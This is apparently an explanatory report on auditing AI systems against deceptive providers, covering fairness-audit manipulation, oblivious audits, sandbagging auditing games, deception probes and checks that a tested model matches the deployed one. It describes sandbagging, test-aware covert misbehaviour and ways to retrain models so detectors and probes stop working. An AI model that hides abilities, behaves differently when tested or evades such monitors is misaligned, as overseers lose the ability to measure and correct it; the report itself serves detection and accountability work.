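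Meta's handling of scam ads is still in dispute. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) announces a preliminary finding that the company failed to protect its users from these ads. It criticises Meta's risk assessments and safeguards but does not mention the Ad Library searches. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

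The Japanese regulators' searches were predictable. A more careful regulator could hide who is asking, what the right answers are, or which answers it will read.

### Two changed answers out of 400

Most research on these defences concerns fairness audits of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The usual test is for demographic parity, which means that a program approves two groups at the same rate. The gap is

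d = (share of group 1 approved) − (share of group 0 approved).

The regulator sets a tolerance, ε, and the provider passes if the gap is no larger than ε in either direction. A bank whose program approves 55% of men and 48% of women has a gap of 0.07, so it would fail if the tolerance were 0.05.

A provider that knows the questions can pass very cheaply. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that it must change at least

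(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of people in the test from the smaller group. Suppose the test has 400 questions, half about each group, and the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The provider then needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the test, one change is enough.

The tester can include some canaries, which are questions whose true answers the tester already knows. If a provider changes m of n answers and the test contains k canaries, the chance of catching at least one change is

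1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

Here q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the tester would catch the two changes only about 2% of the time. Catching them 95% of the time would take about 750 canaries, which is more than the number of questions in the test.

### Asking through ordinary accounts

Regulators often test a company through an interface the company sets up for audits. A dishonest company could connect that interface to a fairer program than the one its customers use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that a tester who sees only the audit interface cannot detect this if the answers meet the fairness rule. The paper proposes checking those answers against a source the company does not control, such as what ordinary users see.

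The two sources rarely match exactly. The audit interface might record a person's gender, for example, while an ordinary page shows only a name, so the tester has to infer the gender. In the experiment by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, such inferences were right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and a company that had changed a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. The researchers report a 70% chance of detecting manipulation with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries.

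The tester has to measure the error rate of the inferences independently, because if the company could persuade the tester that the inferences were right only 85% of the time, 19 mismatches would look normal.

The comparison also fails if the company recognises the tester's account, because it can then send the same clean answers to both sources. Audits that use scraping or fake accounts often violate platforms' terms of service, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). Researchers can instead ask the company for access to an interface, but companies that vet them first often make them disclose their purpose in advance. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) warns that this disclosure may compromise the study.

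### Keeping the right answers private

A tester can also compare the provider's answers with an answer key. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that recognises every audit question and a tester who has independently collected the right answers. The tester checks whether the provider's answers are fair and whether they are accurate enough to be believable. Changing answers to look fair usually makes them less accurate, so a large number of errors suggests manipulation.

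This does not work if the key is a public dataset. Some possible sets of answers must be both fair and believable, since otherwise the tester could condemn the provider without asking anything. A provider that knows the key can find and submit such a set. Without the key, its best plan is to change as few of its real answers as possible to make them fair, hoping the result is still believable.

Keeping the key private offers only limited help, because the tester has to allow for the mistakes that honest programs make. Suppose an honest program gets 15% of its answers wrong and the tester tolerates 20%. If two groups are the same size, the provider can remove a gap of 10 percentage points between them by changing a tenth of one group's answers, or 5% of the total. Even if every change introduces a new error, the error rate rises to 20%, which is within the limit.

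Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on American census data, predicting whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities. Providers could hide gaps in fairness of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero only for the task of recognising whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy, so competent programs differ little in accuracy and the tester can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, a provider could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 questions.

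A private answer key is most useful where honest systems almost never make mistakes. It is useless if the right answers already satisfy demographic parity, because making the provider's answers fairer then doesn't move them away from the key.

### Hiding which answers the tester reads

In Godinot and colleagues' oblivious audit, the provider sees the questions but doesn't know which answers the tester will read. The provider and the tester agree on a large set of questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the tester a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits the provider to those answers without revealing them. The tester then picks a smaller set of the questions at random and reads only the answers to those.

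The tester reads the committed answers by private information retrieval, a method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. The tester sends an encrypted list with a one at the position of the wanted entry and zeros everywhere else. The provider's computer multiplies this list by the database without decrypting it and returns an encrypted result that only the tester can read. A further check confirms that the result comes from the committed answers.

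The method needs little extra computation because the provider runs its program as usual and encryption affects only the stored answers. Each query to a database of 128 kibibytes, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond. The tester learns no more about the program than from an ordinary audit of the same size, which should make the method easier for companies to accept.

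In the earlier example, suppose the tester draws the 400 questions from a balanced candidate set of 2,000. The provider doesn't know which 400, so it has to make the whole set look fair. It also has to allow for bad luck, since the gap in a random sample can be larger than in the full set. By Godinot and colleagues' theorem, the provider can be at least 1 − δ certain of passing if it changes

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

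answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set and d is now the gap in that set. The square root is the safety margin. For 95% certainty, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 0.21. The provider would then change (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 answers. Five canaries would catch this about 37% of the time, compared with 2% when the provider knew the questions.

### How much does this secrecy add?

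Making 220 changes is enough, but it is not the minimum. Godinot and colleagues treat 220 as a measure of how much the provider must change, but their proof does not show that fewer changes would fail. A provider content with even odds of passing could reduce the gap in the candidate set to the tolerance. That takes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 changes, or 0.5% of the answers, the same share as 2 out of 400. The chance that canaries detect the changes depends on the share of answers changed, not the number, so it is again about 2%.

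Even a 95% chance of passing requires fewer changes than the theorem suggests. If the program approves about half of all applicants, the gap in a random sample of this kind typically differs from the gap in the full set by about 4.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a normal approximation, about 84 changes would be enough. Five canaries would detect these changes about 16% of the time.

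The margin of 0.21 is also larger than most tolerances. To use the theorem, the provider would have to reduce the gap to 0.21 below the tolerance, which is impossible if the tolerance is smaller than 0.21. For example, the American 80% rule, a common standard in employment, requires one group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the other's. The largest gap it could allow is 0.20, and only if the employer accepted everybody in the favoured group.

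This problem comes mostly from the size of the test. With 400 questions and a tolerance of 0.05, even a perfectly fair program would fail about a quarter of the time. In the example, the gap exceeds the tolerance by only 0.01, so a provider that changed nothing would pass about 41% of the time. A larger test would be more accurate, but it would also reduce the safety margin that a cheating provider needs. As the margin shrinks, the share of answers the provider has to change falls towards the share it would have to change if it knew the questions.

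Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to programs trained on three real datasets: credit-card customers, criminal defendants (the COMPAS data) and posts from one day on Twitter (HateDay). They set the tolerance at half of each program's true gap and assumed the provider wanted an 80% chance of passing. The table shows the chance of detection in five of their seven settings when the tester has 50 canaries.

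| Data and groups compared | True gap | Changes if provider knows the audit set | Changes in oblivious audit | Detection if provider knows the audit set | Detection in oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, by education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
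| HateDay, by language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 2% | 3% |

The oblivious audit roughly doubles the chance of detection in most rows, largely because Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider removes the whole gap in that audit but only half of it in the ordinary one, and so changes twice the share of answers. They made this assumption wherever the safety margin was larger than the tolerance. They mention that this happened in some settings, but by their own formula it happened in all seven.

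A normal approximation again gives a smaller benefit. For COMPAS by race, a developer would need at most about 94 changes for an 80% chance of passing, and 50 canaries would catch them about 75% of the time. That is better than the 68% for an ordinary audit, but well short of 90%. In the HateDay data, the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidate set and the gap is tiny, so neither kind of audit would catch much.

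A provider that knows the questions can guarantee a pass with a few changes, but in an oblivious audit it has to change much more or risk failing. A provider that accepted a 50% chance of passing each of five audits would pass all five only about 3% of the time, if the tester drew a new random sample each time. But an honest provider whose gap was exactly at the tolerance would do no better, so a failure alone should not count as proof of cheating.

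The canaries need more care than is apparent from the formula. Godinot and colleagues propose getting the canaries' answers from crowdworkers or from the provider's public interface. Crowdworkers can supply the right answers, but the programs trained on the COMPAS data were right only about two-thirds of the time, so an honest provider would get many of these canaries wrong and look guilty. The tester needs the answers that ordinary customers get from the program, and so has to collect the canaries through ordinary accounts. Without canaries, nothing in the protocol would stop a provider from committing to the answers of a different, fairer program.

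### Audits that repeat

A regulator that monitors a company for years can also keep the timing of its audits secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a score every six months for six years, 12 in all. An auditor checks some of the reports against the true value and flags any difference too large to be sampling error. For a score near 50%, the auditor allows a difference of up to about 3.1 percentage points if the score is based on 1,000 cases, and 9.8 if it is based on 100.

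The simulated company has five tactics. It can report an old value, exaggerate every report by 5 points, pick the most flattering of several estimates, exaggerate while basing its report on fewer cases, or exaggerate only when no audit is due. The auditor has five policies. It can check one report, every third report, or four reports chosen at random. It can also reject reports based on fewer than 500 cases, or audit more often after finding a suspicious difference.

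The auditor caught constant exaggeration at the first audit under all five policies. Exaggerating only between audits always worked if the company knew the dates, so a random schedule was no better than a regular one if the auditor announced it. When the auditor kept the random dates secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulated runs, whether the company always exaggerated or was honest only on the dates when it guessed an audit would happen.

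Secret dates are better at catching persistent cheating than occasional cheating. If the auditor picks 4 of 12 reports at random, a company that exaggerates in one report has a two-in-three chance of escaping, while a company that exaggerates in six has a 3% chance.

Secrecy did not help against a company that cut its sample from 1,000 cases to 100. The 5-point exaggeration then fell within the 9.8-point limit, so even an auditor who checked every report would have missed it. Requiring at least 500 cases stopped this at the first audit, but it would also reject an honest report from a company with fewer cases. Under the policy of increasing audits, the auditor noticed the 5-point difference and checked more often, but never flagged the company because each difference was within the limit.

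Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. With four audits and ordinary sampling error, the auditor wrongly flagged an honest company in 17% to 20% of runs. A stricter limit reduced this to at most 6.5%. But under regular audits, the auditor then took an average of 4.2 rounds, up from 2.7, to detect a company that picked flattering estimates.

These results show how the rules interact, but they don't measure how often real companies cheat. Burnat and Davidson used invented data and did not model what either side would gain or lose, so the simulation cannot predict which tactic a company would choose. They also assumed that an auditor who checks a report learns the exact truth, though finding it out is the hardest part of a real audit.

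### From yes-or-no decisions to chatbots and agents

Testers can question chatbots through ordinary accounts, but the answers may differ from those given through the interface for software developers (the API), even when the developer is honest. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through new user accounts and through the API. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Changing the API's settings and adding the chatbots' standing instructions did not reliably remove the differences.

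Wang and colleagues do not accuse the developers of cheating, and they could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same version of each model. Their results mean that a regulator needs to know the normal difference before treating a larger one as suspicious. They also suggest testing the consumer product directly, which requires no explanation of the difference but can be slow. To stay within the companies' limits, the researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the 30,000 questions needed to find a fault that affects one in 10,000 would take 25 days.

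Testing through an ordinary account also helps little if the questions look like a test. OpenAI's researchers found that a model can recognise almost all transcripts from traditional tests. The tester therefore has to disguise both the account and the questions.

Canaries are weaker evidence with chatbots, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. A single changed loan decision could expose a provider, but with a chatbot the tester would have to ask each canary question several times through both routes and compare how often each kind of answer appears.

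The cryptography of the oblivious audit could handle written answers. Two thousand answers of 4,000 characters each would take up about 8 megabytes, and Godinot and colleagues' method can search a database of 8 gibibytes in under four seconds per query. Agents are harder to test this way because each step depends on the one before, so nobody can list all the questions in advance. Private inference, in which the model works directly on encrypted questions, would remove the need for a list. Godinot and colleagues think it requires too much computation to be practical, even without the checks an audit would need.

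Hiding which answers count is also less useful when a question's topic reveals that it is likely to be scored. Demographic parity is an average over many ordinary decisions, so a provider cheating on it has to choose which decisions to change. The choice is easier for a developer hiding a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, because it can go by topic. If 50 of 2,000 candidate questions concern viruses, it can make the model do badly on all 50, whichever ones the tester reads. Canaries taken from the consumer product would expose this only if customers could get the better answers.

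None of these defences would detect a developer that trains many versions of a model and releases the one whose results suit it best, because the released model would give testers and customers the same answers. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) argues that such selection can escape audits at most levels of disclosure, since nobody edits the chosen model and the developer can leave the search out of its account of how the model was made. Secret questions make this selection harder, because the developer can't test each version on them before choosing.

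An unreleased model has no customers, so a tester has no ordinary accounts to use and no everyday answers to compare with those in the test.

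## Does access to a model's internals defeat concealment?

A tester who can look inside a model or train it further does not have to rely on its answers alone. In experiments, testers with this kind of access have been good at bringing out hidden abilities, but much worse at identifying which models are hiding something.

### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With only black-box access, a tester who sees a system refuse a question about viruses cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and the ability to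 fine-tune it.

Outside-the-box access includes the developer's training data, code and internal test results, as well as technical help from its staff. These can reveal things that no experiment on the model would. A training set full of deliberately wrong answers about viruses, for example, would be hard to explain innocently.

Lobbying the EU in 2021, Google wrote that input/output auditing would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since a clean result from black-box testing is much weaker evidence than one from a full investigation. When they wrote, the known voluntary audits of leading models had used black-box access and limited documentation.

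### What evaluators want under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not define these levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests definitions. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with more information for a model with much greater abilities. The paper suggests reserving white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for models whose abilities have changed fundamentally or whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

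Evaluators also need time. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Written reasoning does not always reveal test awareness, however. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8%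 in the written reasoning.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to at least a model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, it wants them to have whatever access the developer's own evaluators had, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in broader access. But the minimum access it wants is more limited than its paper's title suggests, since Charnock and colleagues would class all of it as grey-box or black-box.

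### An auditing game with five models

The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners tested what auditors could do with this kind of access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five language models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models were, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. Each had a hidden condition that restored its full ability, so the organisers could confirm that the model still had it.

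The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look odd. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Baobab overused double negatives. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was.

The blue team had the models' weights and a small model that it knew to be honest. It spent up to 160 person-hours studying the five models without training them, then up to 80 more with permission to fine-tune them. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

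| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

To be right, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to a model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to an honest one. It was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second, after fine-tuning. It wrongly flagged all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the scoring rules, but its written conclusion after the first phase was just as wrong. The team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

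The blue team had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. In the transcripts, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the honest models' habits looked suspicious. An automated reader took Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign that it was aiming for 50%. Trying different prompts did not separate the honest models from the dishonest ones, because some honest models improved more than Cedar.

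In an easier trial game, where the red team made little effort to deceive, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and flagged no honest ones. The results cover only ten models and one blue team, so they cannot give a general detection rate. They suggest that methods that catch clumsy sandbagging may fail against a developer that has prepared for them.

### Why a little fine-tuning can restore an ability

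Suppose a model knows a lot of chemistry but has learned to answer chemistry questions badly in tests. The knowledge is still in its weights, so further training only has to get the model to use it. A model that is weak at chemistry has to learn the subject, which usually takes many more examples. A large improvement from very little training therefore suggests that the ability was already there.

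In the game, the blue team trained Cedar repeatedly on a single correct worked answer from a stronger model, which was enough to raise Cedar's scores sharply across its tasks. The team had no time to train Yew, and it missed Oak because it ran out of time to try this method on the hacking exercises. The researchers later found that one example would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

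*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) offers some evidence for why such a small change works. In the models studied, the sandbagging depended on a few internal circuits. Resetting those circuits to match an honest version of the model restored the ability about as well as fine-tuning did, without any training. But an outside tester usually has no honest version to copy from, and the method does not yet work against some sturdier ways of suppressing an ability.

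Fine-tuning is better at restoring abilities than at proving that a model hid them. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, but Oak's hidden condition accounted for only 13, so most of the gain must have had another cause. Fine-tuning on one example also raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, though Baobab was not hiding any ability. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

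Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, instead of relying on detecting it. If a model's abilities trigger a rule, a regulator could require this fine-tuning and use the higher score, and it may not need to know why the original score was low. To penalise a developer for cheating, though, it would need other evidence that the developer had hidden the ability.

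### When fine-tuning fails

If a model is hiding only one ability, the training examples have to come from the right task. Oak was hiding one ability, and training it on other tasks did not bring that ability out. Training Cedar on one science question did raise its score on the hacking exercises, by 17 points, but that was because Cedar was sandbagging broadly. A tester looking for a narrow, dangerous skill may therefore need a correct demonstration of that skill, which may be hard to find or unsafe to write.

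For open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can write a good example answer. The tester could instead use reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, but this requires a reliable way to judge them and fails if the model never makes a good one. A model could also perform well whenever it recognises training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a concealed ability if the training examples lack the condition that makes the model underperform. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to fail maths problems only when the prompt contained a certain marker. One was then fine-tuned on 50 correct solutions without the marker, and its accuracy on marked problems fell from 4% to 1%. In an earlier trial with another model and only 25 questions, fine-tuning on solutions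 that included the marker raised accuracy by 20 points.

This problem is less serious when a tester can copy the real test closely. The hidden condition must be present in the test to make the model fail, so examples in exactly the same format will probably include it. The tester would also have to keep everything else the same, including the standing instructions and tools. A developer that controls the fine-tuning service could still treat training requests differently from test questions.

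### Reading deception from activations

A probe is a small classifier meant to detect a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. In the auditing game, the blue team trained probes on the difference between honest and dishonest statements. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks and were probably the best method of the first phase, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and gave no useful signal about Oak. The rules barred the red team from training its models to defeat the probes, but a dishonest developer could do so.

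Soopal and colleagues found that a probe can appear to detect sandbagging when it is mostly detecting fine-tuning. Their probe perfectly separated a sandbagging model from the original model, but it also flagged 99% of examples from honest fine-tuned models. Building probes by comparing sandbagging models with similar honest ones helped within a single training run, but these probes met the researchers' standard on only one of five new runs. Adding more kinds of honest model raised this to two, short of the four they had required.

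The researchers also tested a simpler check that compared the length and wording of a model's answers with and without the marker. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.978 against the first sandbagging model. They then retrained the model twice to remove the signs the check relied on, and the score fell to 0.560. Each retraining took minutes. A developer that knows a regulator's detector could repeat this until the detector stopped working, so a high score against one fixed model is weak evidence that a detector would work against that developer.

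Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), researchers at the UK institute, tested lie detectors more broadly in *Did you lie?*. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. When prompts told models to lie, the typical scores of two probes and a detector based on word probabilities were between 0.81 and 0.85. For 13 models that had learned to lie through training, these scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A separate AI model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had chosen models that stated their hidden beliefs there.

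Cooney and colleagues also question whether many earlier test models were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a probe may have no lie to detect. The same could be true of a model whose developer trained it to give wrong answers about viruses.

### How many questions a probe needs

Srivastava showed that black-box testing can miss a hidden switch that is rarely on in tests but often on in use. A probe that reads the switch directly avoids that problem, but a tester still needs enough questions to average out the probe's mistakes. Srivastava defines a probe's quality as the share of "on" cases it catches plus the share of "off" cases it clears, minus one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0. The sufficient number of questions grows with the inverse square of the quality, so halving the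 quality quadruples that number.

To estimate average harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 39,000 questions with a perfect probe and 158,000 with a probe of quality 0.5. The tester needs that many questions from ordinary use and the same number from the test. These numbers are conservative. If the tester can run the model on questions from ordinary use and recognise harmful answers, grading about 740 answers would be enough, by a standard calculation. A probe is more useful when harmful answers look innocent, such as deliberate errors that resemble honest mistakes.

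The proof also counts every test question towards the estimate of how harmful the model is with the switch on, but only questions that turn the switch on can inform that estimate. If none does, the tester can still learn from real usage how often the switch is on, but can't learn from the test how harmful the model is when it is on.

Whether access to a model's internals defeats concealment depends on the probe's quality, which the developer can influence. Balanced accuracy converts directly into Srivastava's measure of quality. A balanced accuracy of 0.82 gives a quality of 0.64, and 0.65 gives only 0.30. At 0.50, no number of questions is enough to detect concealment. Soopal and colleagues cite research in which models learned to evade even probes they had never encountered in training.

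To correct for the probe's mistakes, the tester must also know how often it makes them in the developer's model. Suppose a probe detects 90% of "on" cases in the tester's practice models but only 15% in the developer's model, and correctly clears 95% of "off" cases in both. If the switch is on in 20% of ordinary use, the probe will flag 7% of questions. The usual correction, using the error rates from the practice models, would turn this into an estimate of about 2%. Testing more questions would make the tester more confident in this estimate without bringing it closer to 20%.

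### Did the developer hide the ability, or did the model?

A developer that hides a model's ability has a reason to defeat the audit. If the model sandbags on its own, its developer may also be deceived and want to help the auditor. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* discusses this second case, in which a misaligned model deliberately underperforms at tasks its developer wants it to do well.

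Concealment can also be accidental. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only hide it. Fine-tuning would then restore the model's ability to use that knowledge, just as it would if the developer had meant to deceive the regulator.

Fine-tuning on good examples is useful in all three cases, because it targets the suppressed ability whatever caused the suppression. But most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities might be harder to elicit from a model acting on its own goals, since it could adapt to the tester's methods.

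Written reasoning is more useful for catching a model that decides for itself to underperform than one whose developer trained it to. The first kind of model may have to work out when to underperform and by how much, and a tester can look for signs of this in its reasoning. A developer can train the habit in directly, so that the model never has to reason about it. Lie detectors may also be less useful against a model trained this way, if it does not represent its wrong answers as lies.

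A tester can also check whether a model is willing to sandbag at all. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that uses harmless data-analysis questions. The researchers tell the model that it has answered ten correctly, and that any model that gets more than ten right will be trained to remove some of its abilities. If the model then does worse, it might also sandbag on other tests. This test would not reliably expose sandbagging that a developer built into a model, because the model might sandbag only on questions about viruses, regardless of the warning.

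Records and staff are most useful for establishing what the developer did. Training data and code may show that it installed the habit, and internal test results may show a higher score than the one it reported. Records can also help with an unprompted model, for example if saved versions from earlier in training could do something that the final version apparently can't. A dishonest developer can withhold or alter records, but it has to keep them consistent with one another and with what its engineers say.

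Even a brief statement from a developer can be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR a statement confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this independently, but, as with a declared assumption, OpenAI would have had to lie to hide a conflicting result.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a version without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Even without the weights, the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Training records contain trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another.

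An evaluator can do most white-box tests without taking a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the evaluator runs analyses on the developer's servers but cannot download the weights. For more sensitive work, the developer can require evaluators to come to a secure site. Charnock and colleagues add background checks, confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of everything an evaluator opens. They point out that other industries already use such measures for inspections.

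These replies are fairly convincing for documents but less so for the most capable models, because a leaked model without safeguards could do more damage than most leaked business records. Deep access also matters most for those models, which favours testing them at a secure site rather than remotely. Tools for analysing a model without revealing it could be an alternative, but Charnock and colleagues say they still need to become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate.

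Part of the cost is staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten negotiations and that a single contact person could coordinate each evaluation. Delay is harder to avoid. A 20-day evaluation can hold up a release, and if the developer keeps improving the model during that time, the evaluators may report on a version that nobody will use.

Remote access also leaves the developer in control of what the evaluator sees. A dishonest developer could send activations from a different model and run the fine-tuning the evaluator requests on that model too. At a secure site, an evaluator can inspect the machines and watch the weights being loaded, but still has to establish that customers will get the same weights.

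## How can a regulator know that the tested model is the one in use?

A developer can give a regulator a model to test and serve customers something else. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider might do this to save money. It can send requests to a smaller model when it is busy, store the weights less precisely (quantisation), drop the earlier part of a long conversation, reduce the time a model spends reasoning, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. It can also change the model's standing instructions (the system prompt).

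Other changes matter more for safety. If a test result depended on a filter, it no longer applies once the company removes that filter, and a model tested without web search may be able to do more when the company adds it. Companies also keep updating their models after release. Many of these changes are routine, and a developer may make them without thinking about the test.

### The Llama 4 ranking

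The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 concerned a commercial ranking, not a legal test. On LMArena's Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score, much like a chess rating. A model with a lead of d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its contests with the lower-rated model, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

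When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it credited an "experimental chat version" of the model with a score of 1417 on LMArena (Willison, 2025). LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), though many models' scores were close together.

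Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid custom versions. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

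Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that large developers had also been testing many unreleased variants on the site. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 anonymous models to Meta, or 43 including a separate ranking for models that handle images. A developer could see every variant's score and publish only the best. To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

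LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It noted that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. It estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes, enough to raise its win rate from 50% to 51.6%, and said the benefit shrinks as new votes arrive. It also objected to the paper's simulation, in which the benefit depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The paper puts the benefit at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking.

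The complaint stands despite the overlapping margins of error, because a developer that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this benefit, but the developer still gains by choosing the variant that voters like best. Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for skipping over this selective publication.

LMArena's policy, updated in May 2025, allows only publicly available models in the ranking. If a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the score is "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. The policy requires outside hosts, but not the model's own developer, to keep a listed model unchanged. Singh and colleagues had warned that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version matched the one the public could use.

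### Comparing answers statistically

The cheapest check needs no help from the company. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of live answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. The tester asks both the same 25 or so questions, about 10 times each, because a language model's answers vary. The similarity of two answers to the same question depends on how many positions have the same character in both. The tester then calculates

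D = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the live sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.200 within each sample and 0.185 between them, D is 0.03. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often D is at least 0.03.

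In trials with quantised or watermarked models, the test typically detected the change 77.4% of the time. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test questions were about something else.

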